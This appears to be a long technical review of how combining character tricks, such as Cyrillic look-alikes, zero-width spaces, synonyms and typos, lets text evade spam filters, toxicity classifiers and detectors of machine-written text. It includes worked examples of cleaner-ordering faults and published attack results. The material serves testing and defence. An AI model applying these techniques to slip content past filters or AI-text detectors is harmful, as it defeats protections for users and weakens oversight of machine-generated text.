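| Invisible characters | +1 | 0.73 | flagged |
| Both | −1 | 0.27 | missed |

The two techniques don't affect each other here. Each lowers the raw score by 2, and together they lower it by 4. The message started 3 above the threshold, so either technique alone leaves it 1 above, while both together put it 1 below and change the classifier's decision.

In this example, either technique alone is enough when a message's margin is below 2, and both together fail when it is above 4. Messages with margins between 2 and 4 evade the classifier only when the techniques are combined. A large interaction therefore requires many messages to have margins just above what one technique removes.

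Twice as many look-alikes would also lower the raw score by 4, if each swap did equal damage. A used-up margin therefore produces an interaction, but isn't by itself a reason to mix techniques when the number of changes is fixed. Mixing becomes worthwhile when more of one technique has no further effect, as happened with look-alikes in Creanga and Dinu's test beyond 20 per cent of the characters. If invisible characters could still lower the scores of the texts that look-alikes failed to hide, a mixture would do better than any number of look-alikes.

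An early experiment fits this explanation. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) describes a 2018 study that tested four simple changes on hate-speech classifiers: putting a space after every character, removing all spaces, adding the word "love", and removing all spaces before adding "love". The last change worked best, probably because removing the spaces hid the offensive words and "love" gave the classifier something harmless to recognise. It needed only a few more characters than removing the spaces alone, so the extra edits explain little of the difference. The ranking doesn't establish combined evasion, because a combination can work best even when the single changes also fool the classifier.

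A classifier with a wide margin can withstand a lot of tampering with its input. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, generally kept giving high spam probabilities after mild substitutions, spacing changes and the addition of a short harmless phrase. But the probability can stay high even when the raw score drops sharply. If an alteration cuts the raw score from 8 to 4, the classifier loses half its margin, but the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98. A tester who records raw scores will see how close the classifier has come to failing.

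### Fragmentation across tokens

A model can often recognise a word from one intact piece. Suppose that a tokeniser splits "funding" into "fund" and "ing", and that the sender has a look-alike only for the letter i. The zero-width space goes between u and n:

| Version of "funding" | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | fund, ing |
| Cyrillic і | fund, Cyrillic і, n, g |
| Zero-width space | fu, zero-width space, nd, ing |
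| Both | fu, zero-width space, nd, Cyrillic і, n, g |

Either change alone leaves one familiar piece, and the model may be able to infer the rest from that piece and the neighbouring words. Making both changes removes both familiar pieces.

The same can happen between words. If a message contains both "funding" and "loan", and either word is enough for the classifier to flag it, a technique that hides one word may barely lower the score. Adding a second technique that hides the other word removes all the evidence and lowers the score a lot. The raw scores would therefore look different from those of a used-up margin, and a tester who predicted the combined drop from the single drops would greatly underestimate it.

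Two zero-width spaces could also break both "fund" and "ing" with the same number of edits, so mixing techniques helps only if something limits each one on its own. In the example, the list of look-alikes limits the swaps. For invisible characters, the limit might be a rule that flags any word containing more than one. A sender who uses one invisible character and one look-alike avoids that rule and still breaks both pieces.

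The fragmentation explanation is an inference from how tokenisers work. Tests of single techniques support its first step, that unusual characters replace familiar tokens with rare ones and lower accuracy. To test the rest, one could keep the number of edits constant and vary only whether they fall in the same token or in different ones. If fragmentation is the cause, spreading the edits over more tokens should lower accuracy more.

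### Cleaning steps that obstruct each other

A cleaner can undo each of two techniques alone and still fail when they occur together. Suppose a cleaner first replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, but only where the result is a word in its dictionary, and then deletes invisible characters. During the first step, it treats an invisible character as a break between words.

Each rule is reasonable. The dictionary protects Russian words, and a zero-width space does mark a word break in Thai and Khmer. In the table below, bold marks a Cyrillic о and a middle dot marks a zero-width space:

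| Test | Input | After the look-alike step | After the deletion step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look-alike alone | inv**о**ice | invoice | invoice |
| Invisible character alone | invo·ice | invo·ice | invoice |
| Both | inv**о**·ice | inv**о**·ice | inv**о**ice |

In the combined test, the zero-width space splits the word into "invо" and "ice". Replacing the Cyrillic letter would give "invo", which isn't in the dictionary, so the cleaner keeps the Cyrillic letter. It then deletes the zero-width space and passes "invоice" to the classifier with the Cyrillic letter still in it. Deleting the zero-width space first fixes this. The cleaner then checks the whole word and replaces the Cyrillic letter because "invoice" is in the dictionary.

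The position of the invisible character can change the test result. If it falls after "in", the remaining fragment is "vоice", which the cleaner repairs because "voice" is a dictionary word. The result is "invoice", and the cleaner passes the test. The other five positions all expose the fault, so a tester who tried only one position could miss it.

This failure doesn't depend on margins or training, and a better classifier could compensate only by recognising the damaged word. The failure can be tested for without a classifier by running the cleaner on its own output, which should not change. Here a second pass changes the damaged word to "invoice", which proves that the first pass was incomplete.

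The "invoice" example is constructed, and anyone can verify it by following the two rules, but it doesn't show how often real systems have this fault. The cleaner in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) removes or normalises invisible characters before it maps suspicious characters to ordinary ones, which is the safe order for "invoice". A cleaner that replaced every look-alike unconditionally would get this word right in either order. The fault arises because one step's replacements depend on text that a later step has not yet repaired.

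Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) encountered a related problem with images in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*. They trained a separate program to undo each kind of damage, such as blur or inverted colours, and ran the programs one after another on images with several kinds. The results were relatively poor for images with two or three kinds of damage, which they attributed largely to the programs' sensitivity to running order.

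### Training on each alteration but never on the pair

Adversarial training trains a classifier on altered examples with the correct labels. If half the altered examples contain look-alike characters and the other half contain invisible characters, the model may learn to handle each kind without training on any text that contains both. Its performance on such texts depends on how well it generalises.

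Mason and colleagues tested this on images. They trained models on clean images and on images with one of six kinds of damage: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. Then they tested the models on 160 combinations, including all 30 ordered pairs. On three sets of images (handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces), accuracy on each kind of damage alone was close to that of a model trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell as more kinds were combined, and with five or six it was rarely better than guessing.

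The models did far better than chance on pairs, so some of what they had learned from single kinds of damage carried over. But with ordinary training, they didn't reach the ceiling on any pair. Two kinds of damage leave less of the image to recognise for some pairs, but lost information can't explain the shortfall on inverted colours with a quarter turn, because both changes are reversible. A second form of training, which encouraged a model to represent the clean and damaged versions of an image alike, helped only slightly.

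For text, the evidence is less direct. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that individual training methods can fail to protect consistently beyond a narrow range of manipulations, while a combination of methods protects well across the range. These results come from applying one manipulation at a time. They support the idea that training protects against roughly the manipulations its examples contain, but they don't measure the effect of using two manipulations together.

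Bespalov and colleagues found better generalisation. They trained their tweet classifier on examples from five other attack methods, then attacked it with their own search, which can mix synonyms with character changes. The training reduced the search's success rate from 72 to 6 per cent. This shows that a classifier can resist an attack it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because the five methods may have included similar mixtures. The training also reduced average recall over the classes on unaltered tweets from 71 to 64 per cent.

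A developer could test whether a classifier fails because its training data lacks paired techniques. This would involve training two copies on the same number of altered texts. The first copy's texts would each use one technique, and some of the second copy's would use both, within the same edit budget. If the second copy does much better on new combined texts and equally well on the rest, the missing pairs caused the failure.

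## Does resistance to each perturbation imply resistance to their combination?

Resistance to each of two techniques doesn't imply resistance to their combination, because combining them produces texts that neither can produce alone. The inference does hold in special cases, but these depend on properties of images that text lacks.

### Three sets of altered texts

Let x be a message, and let S₁(x) be the set of texts that one technique can make from it within an edit budget. Let S₂(x) be the corresponding set for a second technique. Making no change is always allowed, so both sets contain x.

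An adversary who may use only one technique per message chooses from the union of the two sets, S₁(x) ∪ S₂(x). An adversary who may apply the first technique and then the second chooses from their composition:

S₂∘S₁(x) = every text z that belongs to S₂(y) for some y in S₁(x)

The composition contains the whole union because the adversary can leave the text unchanged in either step. The adversary can produce any text in S₁(x) by changing nothing in the second step, and any text in S₂(x) by changing nothing in the first.

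A third set lies between these two. It contains the texts that use both techniques but keep to k edits in total, which is the condition in the definition of combined evasion. The full composition allows k edits of each kind. For "teapot", with its four replaceable letters and at most one zero-width space in each of its five gaps, the three sets have these sizes:

| Set | k = 1 | k = 2 | No limit |
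| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union | 10 | 26 | 47 |
| Both techniques, k edits in total | 10 | 46 | 512 |
| Both techniques, k edits of each | 30 | 176 | 512 |

A classifier resists a set if it flags every text in it. Call the share of messages for which it does so the worst-case recall. Adding texts to a set can only lower this figure, so:

recall (full composition) ≤ recall (shared budget) ≤ recall (union)

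In the invented spam example, the single-technique results imply recall of at least 88 per cent against the union, but they imply no minimum for the composition. A classifier could flag every text in the union and still miss one combined version of every message, which would make its worst-case recall against the composition zero.

This could happen to a developer who runs two filters side by side, one trained on look-alikes and the other on invisible characters, and flags any text that either filter flags. The pair may catch every text that uses only one technique, but neither filter was trained for texts that use both.

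A single model that has to resist both perturbations can be less accurate than two models that each resist one. Tramèr and Boneh describe a simplified task in which one classifier has an error rate below 10 per cent against pixel noise and another has an error rate below 10 per cent against small shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42 per cent over the two. The loss of accuracy was smaller on real images of digits. Separate models reached 91.4 per cent accuracy against noise and 94.6 per cent against rotations and shifts, while the joint model from the last section reached 83.8 per cent against the worse of the two.

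### When mixing gains the adversary nothing

Tramèr and Boneh prove that an attacker gains nothing against a linear classifier by mixing, within a shared budget, two kinds of pixel noise with different limits, such as a cap on the change to each pixel and a cap on the total change.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the worst noise of one kind lowers its raw score by 4 and the worst of the other kind lowers it by 6. Combining half of each lowers the score by 2 + 3 = 5. Every mixture lowers it by a weighted average of 4 and 6, so none does more damage than the stronger noise alone. A linear classifier that resists the union therefore resists all the mixtures, and so does any model that behaves linearly within the permitted range of noise. Tramèr and Boneh regard the small drop in their experiment with two kinds of noise as consistent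 with this theorem.

The theorem depends on the two kinds of noise sharing a budget. If both were applied at full strength, they would lower the score by 10, enough to eliminate a margin that neither would eliminate alone.

It also doesn't extend to rotations and shifts, even for a linear classifier. In Tramèr and Boneh's simplified task, one feature of the image strongly indicates the label. A shift moves that feature to one of N positions, and a short shift can do as much damage as a long one. They construct an input with a margin of 1.1 units, on which the worst noise and the worst shift each remove 1 unit, so neither changes the label alone. The worst shift uses only 2/N of the movement budget. If N is 49, as it is for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, that leaves 96 per cent of the noise budget. Combining the shift with the remaining noise removes about 1.96 units and changes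 the label.

Non-linear models can fail against a combination even when both changes are pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh's counterexample has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) about 98 per cent of the time, and at least 200 weak features that each lean slightly towards the label. With 200 weak features, one adversary may change every feature by up to 0.21, and another may make changes that add up to 3, distributed in any way. A suitable non-linear classifier is right at least 65 per cent of the time against an adversary who must choose one of these options. An adversary who mixes them can use two thirds of the first budget, or 0.14 per feature, to cancel the lean of the weak features, and a third of the second to set the strong feature to 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

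### Why text has no half-strength edits

An adversary can change a pixel by half the permitted amount but cannot swap a Latin letter halfway to a Cyrillic one. A program could average the two letters' embeddings inside a model, but no text a sender can type would produce that average. The closest equivalent in text is to split the permitted number of edits between the perturbations.

The linear theorem doesn't survive this change. Suppose that a classifier adds up independent contributions and that the budget is two edits. The most damaging look-alike lowers the raw score by 3 and the next by 1, and the same is true of invisible characters:

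| Edits | Drop in raw score |
| --- | --- |
| Two look-alikes | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Two invisible characters | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| The best of each | 3 + 3 = 6 |

A message with a margin of 5 resists either technique alone but fails against the mixture, even though the classifier is additive. Halving pixel noise halves the damage, but an adversary who halves the number of edits keeps the most damaging ones. In the example, half the edits do three quarters of the damage. The theorem would carry over if all edits within a technique did the same damage. The example also requires each technique to have a target that the other can't damage as much, such as a word with no letters that have look-alikes.

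A developer therefore can't rely on the linear result for text, even with a very simple classifier.

### Both changes at full strength

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, object that a shared budget unreasonably limits the adversary. People can't distinguish a slightly rotated image from the same image with faint noise added, so an adversary has no reason to use less of one perturbation when adding the other. They therefore allow the full amount of both.

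The same argument applies to look-alikes and invisible characters, because readers notice neither. It is weaker for visible changes such as digits and spaces, which make a text harder to read as they accumulate. Testers can use the full composition to better estimate the risk from hidden characters, and the shared budget to help separate the effect of mixing perturbations from the effect of making more edits.

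In a simplified task like Tramèr and Boneh's, Rowe and colleagues prove that no linear classifier beats guessing against the full composition, although one can get more than 99 per cent of unaltered inputs right. They add that deep networks may do better. To find out, they trained several networks on small colour photographs and attacked them with noise, with rotations and shifts, and with both. The last column of this table is the accuracy one would expect if the two changes acted independently, calculated from the other columns in the same way as for recall in the last section:

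| Altered images used in training | Plain | Noise | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two | Both | Both, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worse of the two for each image | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% | 46% |
| Both changes on every image | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% | 33% |
| Noise, rotation or both, at random | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% | 45% |

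The first network shows that resistance to each perturbation does not imply resistance to their combination. An adversary who chose the worse change for each image hardly did better than one who always used noise, but combining the changes cut accuracy from 49.9 to 14.3 per cent. On handwritten digits, the same training gave 91.3 per cent accuracy against the worse of the two changes and 44.5 per cent against both combined.

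Part of the shortfall may arise because the combined attack has two full budgets and so can change the input more in total. The true accuracy against both changes could also be lower than the table shows, because Rowe and colleagues searched 300 rotations and shifts for the worst one and added noise only to that. A different rotation might have been worse once the noise was added.

### More changes, and their order

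Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and pixel noise can all follow one another on the same image. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, tested such sequences on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on sequences of all six changes:

| Changes applied | Ordinary network | Trained on sequences |
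| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| The same plus rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| The same plus brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| The same plus contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| The same plus pixel noise | 0.0% | 11.8% |

The ordinary network's zero accuracy in the final row is weak evidence about combinations, because noise alone reduced the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's unprotected models to zero. The steady decline in the rows above it doesn't show that the changes interact either, since independent changes would also lower accuracy step by step.

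The leaderboard in Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), *CARBEN*, a web demonstration and benchmark for such sequences, makes a rough comparison possible. It lists each model's accuracy against noise alone, against the five other changes together, and against all six. The three leading models on the small colour photographs in 2022 had these results:

| Model | Noise alone | Five other changes | All six | All six, if independent |
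| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on sequences | 41.9% | 70.3% | 21.7% | 35% |
| Trained with generated images, smaller | 56.9% | 22.2% | 6.6% | 15% |
| Trained with generated images, larger | 66.1% | 17.4% | 4.9% | 13% |

Accuracy against all six changes was 8 to 13 points below the prediction. For the three leading models on ImageNet, the shortfall was 1 to 4 points. Most of the damage there would be expected from the separate changes, although predicted accuracies of 4 to 13 per cent leave little room for a larger gap. Noise alone was also tested with a stronger attack than the noise step in the sequences, which makes the predictions too low and may hide some of the interaction.

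The order in which the three models in the table rank against noise is reversed when they face all six changes in sequence. Across ten leading models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.38, which is compatible with no relationship given so few models. A developer who chose a model for its resistance to noise would have learned little about its resistance to the sequence. The leading model is Hsiung and colleagues' own, and it had an advantage because they had trained it on the kind of attack used to rank the models.

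The order of the changes matters for images. With all six changes applied to the small photographs, a network trained against noise kept 10.8 per cent accuracy when the order was random and 3.7 per cent when Hsiung and colleagues optimised it. With pairs of changes on ImageNet, a noise-trained network misclassified 72.3 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly when a change of hue came before the noise, and 64.6 per cent when it came after. One likely reason is that the attack can fit noise to the colours already in the image, while a later change of colour may disrupt the noise.

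Swapping a letter for a look-alike and inserting an invisible character give the same string in either order, unless one change creates or removes a place for the other. For example, replacing the m in "lamp" with "rn" gives "larnp", and a zero-width space can then go between the r and the n. A sender who inserts the space first can't put it there, because the m is a single character.

The relation between the sets holds for any kind of data, and text classifiers, too, can resist the union and fail against the composition. The percentages from these image experiments don't transfer to text, so tests on text are needed to find out how common such classifiers are.

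### Guarantees for altered strings

A failed attack doesn't prove a classifier is safe, because another search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that no text in a stated set changes the classifier's label, so it covers only the combinations of perturbations that the set contains.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, provide a language for writing such sets down. A specification lists transformations, each with a limit on how often it may occur:

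S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

Each transformation T has a pattern that determines where it applies and a function that lists the possible replacements. A look-alike rule could replace a Latin a with a Cyrillic а, and setting δ = 1 would allow one such swap per text. When texts are short and the limits are small, a program can generate every permitted variant and check its label. Zhang and colleagues use "exhaustive accuracy" for the share of original texts whose variants are all labeled correctly.

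One of their tests used a small character-level network that judges whether film reviews are positive. They allowed one inserted letter and one substituted letter, both from neighbouring keys on the keyboard:

| Training | Plain accuracy | Accuracy under a search-based attack | Exhaustive accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77.0% | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 71.6% | 65.0% | 55.2% |

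The search used the network's gradients to look for damaging edits and missed many of them. A tester who relied on it would have reported that the ordinary network withstood the combination on half the reviews, when the true figure was a quarter.

Checking every text soon becomes impossible, because a text of 300 characters has about 20 billion versions with up to four deletions and one substitution. For changes that preserve the length of the text, Zhang and colleagues instead represent each text as a point, using the embeddings of its characters as coordinates, and record how far every single edit moves that point. They multiply these movements by the total number of permitted edits and draw a box around the results. The box contains every permitted combination, so if the network gives the right label throughout the box, no permitted combination can change the label.

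This covers look-alikes but not zero-width spaces, because an insertion shifts every later character. The training method handles insertions and deletions by search, which proves nothing about the texts it doesn't try. A guarantee for look-alikes combined with invisible characters would therefore still require checking, in some way, every version of the text with characters inserted.

### Combinations outside the guarantee

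The specification also requires the patterns to match separate parts of the original text, so that each character is involved in at most one transformation. The box depends on this rule because the movements of two edits add up only if the edits affect different characters.

Suppose a specification for "teapot" permits one look-alike and one zero-width space, and that the insertion rule matches a letter and puts the space to its right. There are four possible swaps and five possible insertions, which make 20 combinations. The specification leaves out the four in which the space directly follows the swapped letter. Other combinations fall outside it for similar reasons:

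| Combination | In the set? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyrillic а in "teapot", zero-width space after the first t | yes | the edits use different letters |
| Cyrillic а in "teapot", zero-width space directly after it | no | both edits use the a |
| Cyrillic а in "teapot" with a dot below | no | both edits use the a |
| "Teapot" stored backwards with a direction control, one letter Cyrillic | no | the reversal uses all six letters |
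| "Lamp" with "rn" for m and a zero-width space between r and n | no | the space needs a gap that isn't in the original |

The missing versions can matter. In the "invoice" example, a guarantee of this kind would include four of the five zero-width space positions that exposed the fault in the cleaner, but omit the one directly after the Cyrillic о.

A developer can close some of these gaps within the specification language. If the insertion rule may match the letter on either side of the insertion point, all 20 combinations for "teapot" are in the set, because one of the two neighbours is always free. For a swapped letter with a dot below, the developer can add a merged transformation that makes both changes at once. The number of merged transformations grows quickly with the number of techniques. Four techniques that can all affect the same letter require 11, even if their order makes no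 difference.

A guarantee based on edit distance would avoid the problem. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, and it does not depend on whether the perturbations overlap. "Teapot" with a Cyrillic а and a zero-width space directly after it is two edits from the original. The altered "lamp", with "rn" in place of "m", is also two edits away if the invisible character is left out. A guarantee for all texts within two edits would cover every combination of two single-character substitutions or insertions. It would also cover visible edits that change the meaning, such as the single edit from "now" to "not". The permitted distance therefore has to stay small, or the guarantee will require the same label for texts that should have different ones.

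## How much do combined tricks lower detection in published tests?

In published tests on text, combining techniques made classifiers miss anywhere from none to nearly all of what they otherwise detected. Most of these tests measure the combination but not each technique separately, so they don't show how much the combining itself contributed. The results from before 2025 are dated because they cover BERT-type classifiers and detectors built for older language models. They are now useful mainly because they compare several attacks on the same classifier.

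### Synonyms with and without character changes

ToxicTrap, the word-by-word attack by Bespalov and colleagues, is one of these older tests. Its recommended recipe pools 20 synonyms with four kinds of character change, including look-alikes, and the search picks from this pool for each word. Bespalov and colleagues attacked two classifiers of Wikipedia comments, one that labels a comment toxic or harmless and one that names the type of abuse, and a third that labels tweets. The success rate is the share of correctly labelled abusive texts that the search then got past the classifier:

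| Classifier | 20 synonyms per word | 50 synonyms per word | 20 synonyms plus character changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, toxic or harmless | 96.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Wikipedia, type of abuse | 95.9% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Tweets | 66.7% | 70.0% | 72.2% |

The pooled recipe changed about the same share of the words as synonyms alone did (19.4 against 18.9 per cent in tweets), so its advantage doesn't come from changing more words. It may come from having more options. Going from 20 synonyms to 50 adds no new technique, but it produced 60 to 70 per cent of the gain from the character changes. The pooled search needed fewer queries, however, at 48 per tweet against 81 for the search with 50 synonyms.

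A stronger search raised the attack's success more than adding four kinds of character change, which gained less than 6 points. Beam search keeps several partly altered versions of a text at once, while the ordinary search keeps only the best one. Switching to beam search raised the pooled recipe's success on tweets from 72.2 to 90.1 per cent, at 442 queries per tweet.

Adding character changes to synonyms produced a gain of 2.5 to 5.5 points. Without a result for character changes alone, it is unclear whether the combination works better than the stronger of the two methods by itself.

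The results can't count as combined evasion in any case, because synonyms alone defeat these classifiers and leave little for a second technique to remove. The tweet classifier labelled 96.6 per cent of the abusive tweets correctly before the attacks. Synonyms reduced that to about 32 per cent, and the pool reduced it to about 27. The first Wikipedia classifier caught 59.8 per cent of toxic comments at first, about 1.9 per cent after synonyms and about 0.4 per cent after the pool.

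Some of the successes are doubtful too. In one published example, the search replaced a swear word with "lousy", and a classifier that then labels the tweet harmless may well be right. Look-alike characters don't have this problem because the word stays the same. However, one of the published look-alikes is a monospace t, which NFKC normalization turns back into an ordinary t.

### Pooling edits and stacking them

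ToxicTrap alters one word at a time, picking one change from the pool for each. The finished text can have a synonym in one place and a look-alike character in another, but the search doesn't use stacking, which would put both a look-alike and an inserted character into the same word.

Pooling covers far fewer versions than stacking, even for a tiny message. Suppose a message contains "teapot" twice, and each word can have at most one Cyrillic letter and one zero-width space. Each word then has 10 versions under pooling and 30 under stacking, which gives 10² = 100 and 30² = 900 versions of the whole message. A search restricted to pooling therefore misses 800 of the 900 versions.

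A pooled search can find failures that build up across words, as when one technique hides "funding" and another hides "loan", but not failures that need two edits in the same word. The cleaner that left a Cyrillic letter in "invoice" would pass a pooled test, because it repairs words that have only a look-alike or only a zero-width space.

Even when the search could mix techniques, it may often have used only one, because it stops as soon as the text gets past the classifier. A text that succeeds after one changed word contains only one kind of change. Bespalov and colleagues don't report how many of their successful texts contained two or more kinds. The attack also didn't include invisible characters, so it didn't test the pair of techniques that is hardest for a reader to see.

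### Retraining on the pooled attack

Training on ToxicTrap's own output protected the tweet classifier well and the Wikipedia classifiers poorly. These are the success rates of the pooled attack before and after:

| Classifier | Ordinary training | Trained on the pooled attack | Average recall on plain text, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, toxic or harmless | 99.3% | 60.3% | 79.4% → 81.1% |
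| Wikipedia, type of abuse | 98.8% | 71.7% | 51.5% → 53.5% |
| Tweets | 72.2% | 11.2% | 71.0% → 72.3% |

The training didn't reduce average recall on plain text, and it made the attack take more work. Against the retrained Wikipedia classifier in the first row, the search changed 13 per cent of the words instead of 7 and made 104 queries instead of 48. But a classifier trained on the attack it faced still missed three in five of the comments it had caught in plain form.

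One of the five other attack methods that cut the success rate on tweets to 6 per cent uses a similar mixture. It is adapted from an older attack, TextBugger, and combines the same five kinds of change with a shorter list of synonyms, according to the appendix by Bespalov and colleagues. Of the other four methods, three use only synonyms and one uses only character changes.

Because the training included the TextBugger method, which mixes kinds of change, we can't infer from the 6 per cent whether a classifier that learns to resist each kind separately also resists the mixture. Without TextBugger, this would have been close to the experiment needed to test the theory.

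### Separate tests of look-alikes and invisible characters

*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested look-alikes and invisible characters on the same detectors of machine-written text, but applied them separately. Its main results use news-style texts of about 120 tokens from the language model GPT-J. The researchers altered these texts with typos, look-alikes or formatting characters such as the zero-width space, making at most one edit per word. Between two and six typos or look-alikes per text made most of the detectors do worse than guessing.

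Three detectors withstood all three kinds of edit. One looks for a watermark, a statistical signature that the generator adds as it writes, so it works only on text from generators that add one. The other two are classifiers. SimpleAI's developers trained theirs on answers from ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues trained a model based on DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on texts from the generator under test. Wang and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. On average over the character edits, AUC was 108 and 104 per cent of its value on unedited text for the two classifiers, and almost 100 per cent for the watermark detector.

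A tester looking for combined evasion should start with classifiers like these two, because each technique alone fails against them. Wang and colleagues didn't combine the techniques, and the effect of combining them is hard to predict. An AUC above 100 per cent of its plain value means that altered machine text was easier to tell from human text than plain machine text. Only the machine text had been altered, so the detectors may have responded to the odd characters themselves. If so, a second kind of odd character might make detection easier. But it might also make detection harder by breaking up the few familiar tokens that the detectors still relied on.

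A combined test would also have to count edits differently. In Wang and colleagues' measure of edit distance, a zero-width space counts as two and a look-alike as one, so the same nominal budget allows half as many zero-width spaces as look-alikes.

### A mixture that added almost nothing

The same researchers did mix four kinds of typo, and they compared the mixture with each of its parts at nearly the same edit distance (between 16.8 and 18.1 per text). The table gives the percentage of its plain AUC that each detector kept, for six of the ten detectors in that comparison:

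| Detector | Mixture | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution | Transposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLTR | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| DetectGPT, ten samples | 18.0 | 16.0 | 32.6 | 18.0 | 25.2 |
| OpenAI, smaller | 27.6 | 27.4 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| OpenAI, larger | 34.8 | 29.6 | 35.1 | 32.7 | 33.6 |
| SimpleAI | 111.6 | 111.1 | 112.1 | 111.0 | 111.2 |
| DeBERTa | 108.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.5 |

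Four of the ten detectors are trained classifiers, while GLTR and DetectGPT judge a text by how probable its words are under a language model. The mixture of typos hurt only two detectors more than the worst single type did, GLTR and a close relative, and the difference was about one point. DeBERTa did about 11 points better on the mixture than on any single type.

This result is good evidence that variety alone doesn't make an attack stronger, but weaker evidence about look-alikes and invisible characters. All four kinds of typo harm a detector in much the same way, by turning a common word into a rare string, so mixing them can add little. More than half of the typos in the mixture were substitutions, so it partly repeated the substitution attack. The test also allowed at most one edit per word, so it never combined edits within a word.

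### A mixture with no results for its parts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, tested an attack they call "Mixed Edit", which combines look-alikes, formatting characters (the zero-width space, line breaks and vertical tabs) and changes of capitalisation. They ran it on 1,000 machine-written texts against a detector based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Of the texts the detector had caught in unaltered form, 34.7 per cent got past it after the attack.

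Li and colleagues give results only for the whole mixture, not for its parts. Look-alikes could account for all of the 34.7 per cent, or each part could have no effect alone. Li and colleagues credit the mixture to Wang and colleagues, but *Stumbling Blocks* treats look-alikes and formatting characters as separate attacks and doesn't include capitalisation among its twelve. Combining the two papers' results wouldn't show how much each part contributes, because the papers use different detectors, texts and measures.

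Readers can also see parts of the mixture, since capitals scattered through a word are obvious and a line break can be visible.

Training the detector on the mixture reduced the mixture's success rate from 34.7 to 4.6 per cent. This may be because the altered texts in the training data were all machine-written, so the detector could learn to treat any zero-width space or stray Cyrillic letter as a sign of machine writing. It would then resist any combination of such characters, but it would also flag text by people who use them for ordinary reasons. The success rate wouldn't reflect these false positives because it counts only machine-written texts.

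The shortcut doesn't explain a second result as easily. Li and colleagues trained another detector against a search that replaces important words, and the mixture succeeded on only 8.9 per cent of the texts that this detector caught in plain form. So training on one kind of alteration can help a detector resist a mixture of quite different kinds. This suggests that a classifier can resist a particular pair without having seen that pair in training, but it doesn't show how the detector would have done on the separate parts.

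### What people combine when they type

People who want to get a word past a filter use several techniques. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) describes social media users who repeat or drop letters, substitute symbols, change capitals, and combine any of these. Some alterations also make a point, such as changing "republicans" to "repubLIEcans".

Ye and colleagues collected such spellings with ANTHRO, an algorithm that Thai Le and others published in 2022. It groups words from social media by sound and spelling, allowing for characters that look alike. Given an ordinary word, it returns the variants that people have written. The grouping is loose enough that "maim" and "mam" count as variants of each other, so the output needs checking.

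NoisyHate applies these variants to toxic comments from a public dataset. Ye and colleagues used a BERT model to find the word that mattered most to the toxicity score, then replaced only that word with a variant. They asked crowd workers to point out the altered word and to judge whether the result was a plausible substitute for the original. This left 1,339 sentences, 78 per cent of those in which the workers had correctly pointed out the altered word.

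Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google and Jigsaw, flagged 81.4 per cent of the plain sentences and 67.2 per cent of the altered ones at a threshold of 0.5. A BERT classifier flagged 55.7 per cent of the altered sentences. BERT may have been at a disadvantage, because a BERT model had chosen which words to alter. All the sentences in the set are toxic, so the test cannot measure false positive rates.

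Altering one word was therefore enough to lower the service's recall by 14 points, although its developers had apparently fixed some older weaknesses. In an earlier study, doubling one letter of a mild insult had lowered a sentence's score from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues tried the same sentence in 2022, it scored 0.88. Figures for a live service can go out of date within a few years, and these now have too.

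NoisyHate doesn't measure the effect of a second alteration. Ye and colleagues changed only one word per sentence because a single bad variant could lead the workers to reject the whole sentence. Unlike hidden characters, each added visible alteration makes readers less likely to accept a sentence. As a rough estimate, if workers accept 78 per cent of sentences with one altered word, and judge each altered word independently, they would accept about 61 per cent with two and 48 per cent with three.

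The dataset also doesn't show how often people combine techniques. Ye and colleagues sorted each variant into one of five types, with no type for combinations. Before altering the comments, they removed special characters and discarded sentences with non-standard English words, which would have removed many of the combinations commenters had written themselves. All five types are visible and easy to type. Invisible characters are more likely to come from software, as in the spam campaign that split the word "funding".

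### The comparison that is still missing

None of the four studies tests look-alikes alone, invisible characters alone and both together on one classifier:

| Study | Look-alikes alone | Invisible characters alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bespalov and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Li and colleagues | no | no | yes, with capitalisation |
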